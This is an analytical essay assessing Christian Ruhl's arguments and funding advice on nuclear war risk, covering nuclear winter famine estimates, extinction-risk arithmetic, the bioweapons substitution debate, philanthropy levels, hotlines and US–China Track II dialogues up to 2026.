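The calculation reproduces Grilo's 96.8 percent, but that figure overstates how well the line fits. For a line forced through zero, this version of R² measures the improvement over predicting that nobody goes hungry. The usual version, which compares the line with the average of the six scenarios, gives about 91 percent. The line also underestimates hunger in all five smaller wars and overestimates it in the largest. Hunger rises almost exactly in proportion to soot up to 47 million tonnes and then more slowly, as it must when 5.3 billion of the model's 6.7 billion people already have no food.

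Ruhl and Grilo were mostly considering wars of different sizes. Ruhl compared one bomb with a hundred, and Grilo's data start at a hundred. Ruhl also measured size by the number of explosions, while Grilo measured it by soot. Grilo acknowledged that his objection would apply directly to Ruhl's claim only if soot rose in proportion to explosions, which it doesn't in these scenarios. Going from 100 to 250 weapons of the same yield multiplies the number of people who go hungry by 3.6, a superlinear increase, since the number of weapons grows only 2.5 times. Going from 500 to 4,400 weapons multiplies the number of weapons by almost nine but the number of hungry people by only about two. On these figures, a 500-weapon war between India and Pakistan would deserve more of a donor's attention than an all-out war between the United States and Russia if it were more than about twice as likely.

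The near-straight line also depends on politics, because Xia and colleagues assume that every country stops trading food. They calculate that a halt to trade would leave about 5 percent of people, or some 350 million, unfed even with normal harvests. That is more than would go hungry in their smallest war if people ate half of the grain normally fed to livestock. If countries instead shared all food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain they now feed to animals, there would be enough for everybody at 47 million tonnes of soot, but far too little at 150 million. Hunger would then stay near zero through the regional wars and jump for the largest one, which would make the curve strongly superlinear. Grilo adopted a similar threshold in 2024, when he assumed that the world would produce enough food until the soot passed 84 million tonnes. His later model therefore supports Ruhl on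 this point, at least if governments cooperate.

Ruhl replied to Grilo about spending, but he did not answer the regression comment in the thread and does not seem to have addressed it since.

Ruhl did anticipate a different objection, that if the first use of a nuclear weapon broke a taboo and made later use normal, most of the expected damage might follow from that first use, however small the explosion. He replied that breaking a norm can weaken or strengthen it, depending on what happens to the state that breaks it. Limits on aerial bombing collapsed within months in the Second World War. But Syria's use of chemical weapons in the 2010s brought condemnation and limited American-led strikes, and other states did not follow its example. Two conflicting cases can't settle the matter, but they do show that the response to a first nuclear strike would affect later wars as well as the current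 one, which is a further reason to plan that response in advance.

### Collapse without extinction

If deaths level off for the largest wars, the death toll alone can't justify giving those wars special priority. Ruhl bases the argument on what might happen to the survivors. He accepts that nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, and says that none of the scientists who model it claim it would. Many writers on existential risk have therefore treated nuclear war as a lesser threat. They expect that food and fuel stocks would last long enough for survivors to start again, that populations would settle at a size their land can support, and that scattered groups probably wouldn't all die out.

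Ruhl contrasts this view with a 2023 book chapter by Belfield, his co-author on arms races. Belfield questions the assumption that a collapsed civilisation would return to an earlier "stage" of history and then advance again. He argues that modern societies may have climbed a "rungless ladder", with nothing to stop their fall. No global industrial society has ever collapsed, so he considers the historical recoveries that optimists cite weak evidence. Even a successful recovery could go badly, for example if it favoured militarised, totalitarian states. Ruhl lists three existential catastrophes that could follow a collapse: extinction, a permanent failure to recover, and a recovery with terrible values. He thinks donors should therefore give nuclear war higher priority relative to dangers such as advanced nanotechnology, which are less likely to happen but more likely to kill everyone if they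 do.

Seven months later Grilo (2024), in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, put the annual chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 in a trillion. He multiplied three numbers:

- a 1.31 percent annual chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war, from Metaculus;
- a 4.22 percent chance that the world then produces too little food, from a simulation of the number of explosions, their targets and the soot;
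- a one in a million chance of extinction if that happens.

The product is 553 in a trillion. He then took the geometric mean of this and 0.0636 in a trillion, a much lower figure he had derived from deaths in past wars. His post deriving it, *Can a war cause human extinction?*, argues that the usual extrapolations exaggerate how likely the very largest wars are, because beyond some size wars become rare faster than those extrapolations assume.

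The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest input. Grilo took it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. In the comments on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a reader called this a non sequitur because that lifespan is an average over all conditions, while the calculation needs the risk during a famine. The reader added that the same reasoning could show that nuclear war adds no risk at all. Grilo answered that humans normally have so much food that only a severe shortage would put them in the position of an ordinary mammal. But ordinary mammals don't usually lose much of their food supply suddenly. His post also quotes a guess by the climate scientist Luke Oman that the largest nuclear winter would carry an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

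Grilo's way of averaging matters almost as much. Another commenter argued that a donor should average over the possibilities as if placing a bet. If there is a 10 percent chance that the true risk is at least 0.001 percent, the estimate can't be lower than 0.0001 percent, however small the risk is in the other 90 percent of cases. Grilo agreed with the principle but still expected his estimate to stay astronomically low. The principle calls for an arithmetic mean, but he had used a geometric one. The table shows how the estimate changes when either choice changes.

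| Chance of extinction after a global food shortage | Average with the figure from past wars | Annual risk, in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Grilo) | Geometric (Grilo) | 6 |
| 1 in a million | Arithmetic | 280 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Oman's upper guess) | Geometric | 59 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Arithmetic | 28,000 |

The top forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the annual extinction risk at about 3.6 million in a trillion, some 600,000 times Grilo's figure of six in a trillion. Grilo thought it would be very surprising if his model had missed 99.9998 percent of the danger. His critic found that less surprising and cited the bankers whose models had made the mortgage defaults of 2007 look practically impossible. When a model gives a very small number, nearly all of the real risk may come from the chance that the model is wrong. Even someone who gave the forecasters'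 figure a 1 percent chance of being right would arrive at an estimate about 6,000 times Grilo's. The extinction risk may still be very low, but nobody knows enough about a war that has never happened to justify a figure as precise as six in a trillion.

Ruhl's main claim concerns catastrophes short of extinction, so this arithmetic does not test it. Grilo knew this and linked to that section of the guide. He defended extinction as a reasonable proxy, partly because he considered global collapse very unlikely. By one estimate, a Russian first strike could destroy about 65,000 square kilometres, or 3.4 percent of the world's urban land. He also expected survivors to recover, and distrusted appeals to vaguer dangers whenever somebody shows that the measurable ones are small. Still, he called the choice of proxy a crucial consideration that needed more research.

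A commenter answered that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A war that wrecked NATO and Russia could leave China dominant just as someone built artificial general intelligence, helping to lock in a permanent dictatorship. The war could also lead governments to release hidden stocks of biological weapons. Grilo replied that the chance of a nuclear war causing such a lock-in this century might be below one in 100 million, and asked for evidence about the bioweapons. Carl Shulman (2020) had already given some on the Forum in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, where he wrote that the Soviet Union had pursued pandemic weapons for use in such a war.

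Even if a war destroyed only a small area, failed harvests and broken trade far from any explosion could cause a collapse. But Ruhl gives no probability that a war would lead to collapse, or that a collapse would be permanent. If each probability were only 1 percent, Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38 percent a year for a US–Russia war would imply a 380,000 in a trillion annual chance of permanent collapse from such a war, more than 60,000 times Grilo's number. The 1 percent figures are invented for illustration, and nobody in the exchange offered better ones. Ruhl has shown that extinction is too narrow a measure, but not how much including collapse would add to the risk.

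### Would disarmament bring back biological weapons?

Ruhl used total nuclear disarmament, the policy that seems safest, to test his claim that nobody can be sure which policies help. He argued that disarmament could leave the world worse off if states replaced their nuclear weapons with biological ones. One stolen warhead can destroy part of a city, but one stolen sample of an engineered virus, or a leak from a laboratory, could infect the whole world.

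Ruhl cites the bioweapons scholar Malcolm Dando, who says that the Nixon administration gave up biological weapons partly because many countries could make them, whereas few could make nuclear ones. Britain and France also moved money from biological to nuclear programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s. Ruhl takes these decisions as a sign that the two kinds of weapon fill a similar niche. He admits that the cases are not independent, since the three countries were allies, and that some American advisers thought biological weapons had little military use.

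Commenting on the guide, Grilo questioned whether states with fewer nuclear weapons would turn to biological ones. He argued that the reasons for giving up biological weapons still hold, so states looking for a new deterrent should want something that resembles nuclear weapons. He asked whether any nuclear power had recently said it would make this switch. He also asked whether work on biological weapons had grown as the world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 64,000 warheads in 1986 to 9,400 in 2022, as it should have if the two kinds of weapon are substitutes. Ruhl did not reply.

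The test is weaker than it looks, because the nuclear powers kept more than enough warheads to deter one another and had no need to replace them. Ruhl is concerned about what they would do with none. But his evidence shows states moving from biological to nuclear weapons, which doesn't establish that they would move back. The Soviet Union also worked on pandemic weapons while it had a huge nuclear arsenal, which is a problem for his argument because it suggests that a state may want both.

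Even a small chance of substitution could matter, as Ruhl says, but how small depends on how much more dangerous a world armed with biological weapons would be than today's nuclear one, and he doesn't compare the two. If it were ten times as dangerous, disarmament would do more harm than good once the chance of substitution passed 10 percent. If it were twice as dangerous, the threshold would be 50 percent.

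Partial cuts raise a different problem, since a state that keeps only a small arsenal may aim it at cities to deter anyone at all. In Xia's scenarios, where all the weapons hit urban targets, the 500-weapon war uses 89 percent fewer weapons than the 4,400-weapon war but leaves only 53 percent fewer people without food. The two scenarios involve different countries and cities, so the comparison is a rough guide to what arms cuts between the great powers would achieve. Still, it suggests that the targets of the remaining warheads could matter as much as the number a treaty removes.

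## Funding, hotlines and diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

Ruhl's guide also warned donors that the people working on these problems were losing their main funder. The MacArthur Foundation, the largest private funder of nuclear security, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field and planned to finish paying out a final $30 million in 2023. Founders Pledge estimates that nuclear philanthropy totaled about $47 million a year before the withdrawal, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Without MacArthur, the total falls 32 percent to $32 million.

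The subtraction is right only if nobody takes MacArthur's place. In June 2022, Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year because new donors such as Longview Philanthropy were arriving (*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*). Founders Pledge had paid for that analysis after roughly estimating the gap at over $7 million, as it recalls in *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*. A $5 million gap would have reduced the total by about a tenth.

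Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in late 2022, along with its associated charity, the Future Fund. In a May 2024 post, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that the Future Fund would have filled the gap with about $10 million a year. Longview had hired two experienced people to make nuclear grants, and they had about $500,000 to give away in 2023. Todd suggested that a group of smaller donors could specialise in raising that to $3 million a year or more. So Ruhl's larger figure for the loss turned out to be closer than Toma's.

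The size of the drop in funding also depends on the starting year. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists totals of $83.7 million for 2018, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. If those figures are complete, giving had fallen to the "post-MacArthur" level while MacArthur was still making grants. An older overview, GiveWell's *Nuclear security*, put foundation giving at about $30 million a year. Funding in 2023 was lower than in 2018, but perhaps no lower than it had often been.

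### The pitch to donors

In September 2023 Forum members questioned Ruhl in *AMA* (2023), a thread by Lizka and christian.r (Ruhl's username). His colleague Ackva asked for the best short pitch for nuclear giving. Ruhl first said that the field was neglected, with donors spending about a third of the budget of the film *Oppenheimer*. He added that there were cheap opportunities, and that a donor could triple the number of unofficial US–China dialogues on strategic nuclear issues for $500,000. When a reader asked what he had in mind, he explained that only one existed and that starting another would cost roughly $250,000 a year. Doubling the whole field's funding would take about $30 million, which he thought a reasonable bet for donors who accept many failures for a few large successes.

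Ruhl's claim was about the value of additional funding for nuclear security, not that the field should receive more in total than biosecurity or the risks from transformative technologies. A field that should receive less in total than another can still make better use of an extra million dollars if its current funding is further below what it should be.

Whether nuclear security is that far below depends on which funders are counted. One Forum commenter estimated total spending on nuclear security, including by governments, at about $4 billion a year. On that estimate, losing all philanthropic funding would cut the total by little more than 1 percent, and MacArthur's departure cut it by about 0.4 percent. The commenter added that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large nonprofit in the field, ran a deficit in 2022 but still had $79 million in net assets.

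Ruhl had partly answered this in the question thread. He wrote that government agencies and defence contractors do pay outside researchers, but that they follow their own bureaucratic incentives and produce "muddled work" that mostly supports existing weapons programmes and conventional wisdom. This is a fair reason to give government money less weight, but not to ignore it, because his best example of successful philanthropy worked by getting the government to spend billions.

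Ruhl gave two readers different answers about what the field lacked. He told one that it was ageing and had a "small talent pipeline", and the other that it was short of money but had plenty of smart scholars and practitioners available. If the first answer is right, some of a sudden $30 million in funding would be spent competing for the same few experts.

### Fifty dollars for one

The example is Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme to secure and dismantle weapons left behind by the Soviet Union. In the early 1990s MacArthur and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded a report on the danger, written by Ash Carter, a Harvard professor who later became Secretary of Defense. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were already considering legislation, and Carter helped advise them as it was drafted. The 1991 Nunn–Lugar Act provided $500 million, and by 2005 the government had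 spent over $5 billion. The programme eliminated more than 7,500 nuclear warheads.

Founders Pledge estimates that the foundations spent $5–10 million and gives them 10 percent of the credit. That share of $5 billion is $500 million, or 50 times a $10 million investment. By the same method, each million dollars of philanthropy led to the destruction of about 75 warheads.

Ruhl calls the 10 percent subjective, and nothing in the guide supports it over 1 or 30 percent. Since the senators were already at work, the report may mainly have sped up the law. The $5 billion is generous, because it includes more than a decade of later budgets that Congress might have approved or refused regardless of what Carter wrote in 1991. Ruhl also chose a famous success, whereas a donor also has to pay for projects that fail, so the table shows the multiplier if only one such project in ten succeeds and the rest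 achieve nothing.

| Credit to the foundations | Government spending counted | Multiplier for this success | Multiplier if one project in ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 billion | 50 | 5 |
| 1% | $5 billion | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | $500 million (the 1991 Act) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | $500 million (the 1991 Act) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If the foundations deserve 0.2 percent of the credit for the full $5 billion, they moved as much government money as they spent, so this grant was very probably a bargain. The example is much weaker evidence about the average grant for policy research. To judge the average, one would need to know how many foundation-funded reports no senator ever used.

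### Long chains and thin margins

David Manheim, who works on similar problems, wrote in the question thread that this kind of research depends on a long series of steps. It has to raise awareness or attract funding for advocacy, the advocacy has to persuade policymakers, the policymakers have to act differently, and their actions have to reduce the risk. Manheim thought the plan reasonable, but said it could fail at any step, and that having so many steps made the investment hard to justify except by what one already believed.

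Ruhl agreed that this was difficult. He said the most promising approach was his colleagues' work on comparing grants using increasingly rigorous impact multipliers. He also suggested that riskier, higher-leverage projects in global health face the same issue.

Comparing grants removes some of the uncertainty. Suppose a grant works only if four steps all succeed. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the grant works about 6 percent of the time, and if each has a 20 percent chance, it works 0.16 percent of the time. Two sensible people could therefore differ by a factor of almost 40 about the same grant. But they can still agree on which of two dialogues is better if both depend on the same officials paying attention, because the doubtful steps affect both equally and cancel out.

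The steps don't cancel when a donor compares a dialogue with research on emergency food, because the two have different chains of steps. A ranking also doesn't show that the best grant on the list achieves anything. Manheim had asked how to justify the investment at all, and Ruhl's reply is mainly about how to choose after deciding to invest. The comparison with global health is also only partly right, because a health donor who loses faith in policy work can buy mosquito nets, whose effects researchers have measured, while a nuclear donor has no such fallback.

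Manheim had been more pessimistic a month earlier, when Rockwell (2023), in *Nuclear safety/security*, asked why effective altruists did not give nuclear safety and security higher priority. Manheim replied that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for about 70 years, that strong norms already discourage it, and that experts broadly agree "there is little to be done other than on the margin". He added that Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of effective altruist causes, and Longview had both looked into the area and decided to keep it small. Jackson Wagner, who said he was no specialist, guessed that the main obstacle was access. He wrote that effective altruists go to the same parties as researchers at the top AI companies, but that he knew nobody at US Strategic Command or in China's rocket force.

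Ackva replied that this seemed at odds with recent work by Longview and by Ruhl, who argue that the field is very short of money and has plenty of good unfunded opportunities. Ruhl linked to his guide and his work on hotlines. Manheim thanked them for the correction and edited his comment to say that Longview had given the topic significantly more prominence, especially since other funders withdrew. He did not change the claim about expert consensus.

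That claim conflicts with Ruhl's guide, which says experts disagree even about fundamentals, and Manheim cited nobody to support it. Much of the rest is compatible with what Ackva wrote. A donor with a million dollars can only act on the margin, so what matters is how good the marginal opportunities are. Ruhl said in the same thread that he gives biological risks more weight than nuclear ones.

### Hotlines

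Ruhl's suggestions for cheap projects often concerned communication. In January 2023 Ruhl posted a study of hotlines, the direct links that let rival governments talk in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis the Soviet embassy in Washington had to rely on a telegraph messenger to deliver its messages promptly, and Khrushchev once answered Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. The two governments opened a teletype link the following August. According to Ruhl, a hotline can help leaders calm a crisis, keep a war limited, or agree on terms for ending it.

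The evidence that hotlines work is thin. Ruhl sorted the declassified hotline messages from the Six Day War of 1967 and found that 85.7 percent were attempts to manage the crisis, 4.8 percent were threats and 9.5 percent were mixed or unclear. Those percentages match 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21, so probably only one message was counted as a threat. Nobody knows how the crisis would have gone without the hotline. In December 1984 the Soviet Union reportedly used the hotline to warn Washington about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg and came down in Finland. When India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022, the two countries reportedly did not use theirs.

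Ruhl concluded that new hotlines were a poor use of donors' money, since the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them. He was more concerned that existing links might fail in a nuclear war, when leaders would need them to end it, and that China doesn't answer its hotline. In 2001, after an American spy plane made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, US officials tried the link repeatedly and got no response. He advised donors to find out why China doesn't answer before paying for sturdier equipment.

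One reader suggested that governments sometimes leave a hotline unanswered because refusing to talk shows displeasure. In those cases, the reader argued, it helps to have many mid-level officials who know their counterparts and can explain what a president really meant. The reader thought a philanthropist would struggle to get two states to build a hotline, but a nonprofit could simply organise a track 1.5 dialogue, in which officials take part in a private capacity alongside unofficial experts. Ruhl does not seem to have answered this comment, but his post had already recommended unofficial US–China talks about hotlines.

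One reader could not see how a technical paper on better hotlines would lead governments to install them. Ruhl agreed that getting governments to cooperate was "the crucial stage" and suggested dialogues, briefings and lobbying. Better hardware therefore depends on the same kind of persuasion as the dialogues do, and also requires engineering work.

In June 2024 Ruhl nevertheless proposed a new US–China hotline for AI incidents in an article for Lawfare. He described two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants to tell China's military that the system's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that an advanced AI from a third country's laboratory is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only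 minutes to respond. By April 2025 nobody had commented on his Forum post about the proposal.

Three weeks later, Ruhl wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about why the existing US–China hotlines fail. The Biden administration had announced an agreement to reopen military channels after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but progress was slow. Ruhl's article suggests an obvious objection to the drone scenario. American equipment is in trouble near China and Washington makes the call, much as in the Hainan incident, so there is little reason to expect Beijing to answer. The rogue AI scenario is more promising because China makes the call and neither government is to blame.

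### Unofficial talks

That July Ruhl discussed the alternative, Track 2 talks between unofficial experts, often retired officials, in a long post, *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. A theory of change sets out the steps by which a project should produce its result. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, participants in such talks can share expertise, keep communication open during a crisis and build relationships that inform present and future policy.

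All of this depends on participants having influence at home, which they can lose after an election. Some of the fund's grants seem meant to address that. It gave the Institute for Security and Technology $140,000 to develop US–China dialogues on advanced AI that would appeal to the current US administration. It also gave the Hoover Institution $50,000 to work with Brookings on briefing administration officials about the two institutions' own talks.

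Ruhl had launched the fund in October 2022 with *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022), which promised a special emphasis on relations between great powers. By the end of 2025 the fund had received $10.9 million and granted $3.6 million. About three-quarters of the donations arrived in 2025, many of them late in the year. In early December the fund held $7.5 million, more than four times what it had granted that year. This casts some doubt on the idea that cash is the bottleneck, although Founders Pledge expected to spend most of the money in the coming quarters.

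Founders Pledge's grants to Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, are the clearest test of Ruhl's pitch. According to its post *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, the only US–China dialogue on strategic nuclear issues was close to collapse for lack of money, and $200,000 allowed it to resume. Its *GCR Fund 2025 mid year report* (2025) links to a June 2024 Reuters story about the first informal US–China nuclear talks in five years. The one dialogue that Ruhl counted in 2023 had probably been dormant for some time, which makes restarting it more valuable than his talk of tripling suggested. In 2025 the fund gave Pacific Forum another $250,000, the amount Ruhl had estimated a new dialogue would cost, to start one among the United States, China and Russia.

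### Three years later

Clare had asked Ruhl in the question thread to imagine that right-of-boom philanthropy had gone very well, at the 95th percentile of possible outcomes, and to describe the world a few years later. Ruhl chose a three-year period, ending in September 2026. His answer was a hope rather than a forecast, but it was specific enough to compare with what happened.

Ruhl imagined total funding growing by an order of magnitude, which would take it from $32 million to more than $300 million a year. The most visible new money is far smaller. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens launched a joint fund, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the $10.2 million covers two years. That is $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur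 used to spend. Some of it may not be additional, since Carnegie was already the largest funder left in the field. Carnegie also makes its own grants, such as the $3.2 million for seven organisations described in *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025).

The consortium's first round does support Ruhl's view that good projects were going without money. It drew nearly 500 applications, and according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* it paid out $5.4 million from over $68 million in promising proposals, or about eight cents on the dollar. (Longview is raising money for this work and has an interest in calling the rest promising.)

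Ruhl also hoped that about a quarter of the money would go to right-of-boom work, up from the one dollar in thirty he had found earlier. At current funding levels, that would be about $8 million a year. The clearest new example is a $400,000 grant from his own fund for a project on how to end a nuclear war, led by Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute and Jeffrey Lewis. Founders Pledge developed the proposal with Lewis, based on Ruhl's research. The grant made up 24 percent of the fund's grants in 2025, close to the share Ruhl wanted across the field, but it is only a twentieth of the $8 million. It is also no bigger than the George Washington University grant for escalation control in 2017.

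Other funders have moved closer to Ruhl's priorities. Carnegie Corporation of New York has supported simulations that test ways to de-escalate. Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* lists escalation and crisis instability as one of three focus areas for the consortium's second round, which closed to applicants in May 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated Ruhl's count of grants, so the current share is unknown. Reaching a quarter would take about twenty projects the size of Lewis's every year.

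Ruhl's hope for several ongoing dialogues has come closest to being met. Besides the two at Pacific Forum, the fund has supported US–China talks on AI and biosecurity and a small project linking nuclear experts from pairs of rival countries. But Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that all philanthropic funding for backchannel diplomacy involving the United States totals $1–4 million a year. At Ruhl's price of $250,000 each, that would pay for 4 to 16 dialogues across all subjects.

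Ruhl wanted these talks to lead eventually to official ones among the United States, Russia and China about limited war and arms control. At the end of 2025, Founders Pledge was still describing such conversations as ones governments "need but struggle to initiate alone". The closest to an official result is the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear launch. It came after the AI talks that Founders Pledge had helped to fund, but this doesn't show that the talks caused it. The statement also does not include Russia or cover how to stop a war, and formal human control does not rule out the automation bias that worried Ruhl in 2022.

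Formal arms control has weakened. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the deployed strategic weapons of the United States and Russia, provided for on-site inspections, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. When a reader asked in the thread how to get it fully reinstated, Ruhl said he was not really qualified to answer, and that the treaty would have needed a successor anyway. He wanted funders to stop reacting to each piece of bad news and look for arrangements short of a ratified treaty, which conservative administrations might accept and which could include China. The treaty allowed only one extension, which ended in February 2026, so the unofficial talks he had recommended now have more to make up for. An analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, which Ruhl cites in the guide, found that without the treaty both countries could double their deployed warheads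 very quickly.

Ruhl left Founders Pledge to work on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* says that he joined in June 2025, though Founders Pledge lists him as co-lead of its fund for all of 2025 and part of 2026. Founders Pledge has since made Libbie Prescott, a molecular biologist with experience in several US government agencies, its lead on catastrophic risks, as it announced in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*. Ruhl's last Forum post appears to be from December 2024, on whether anyone could turn asteroids into weapons.
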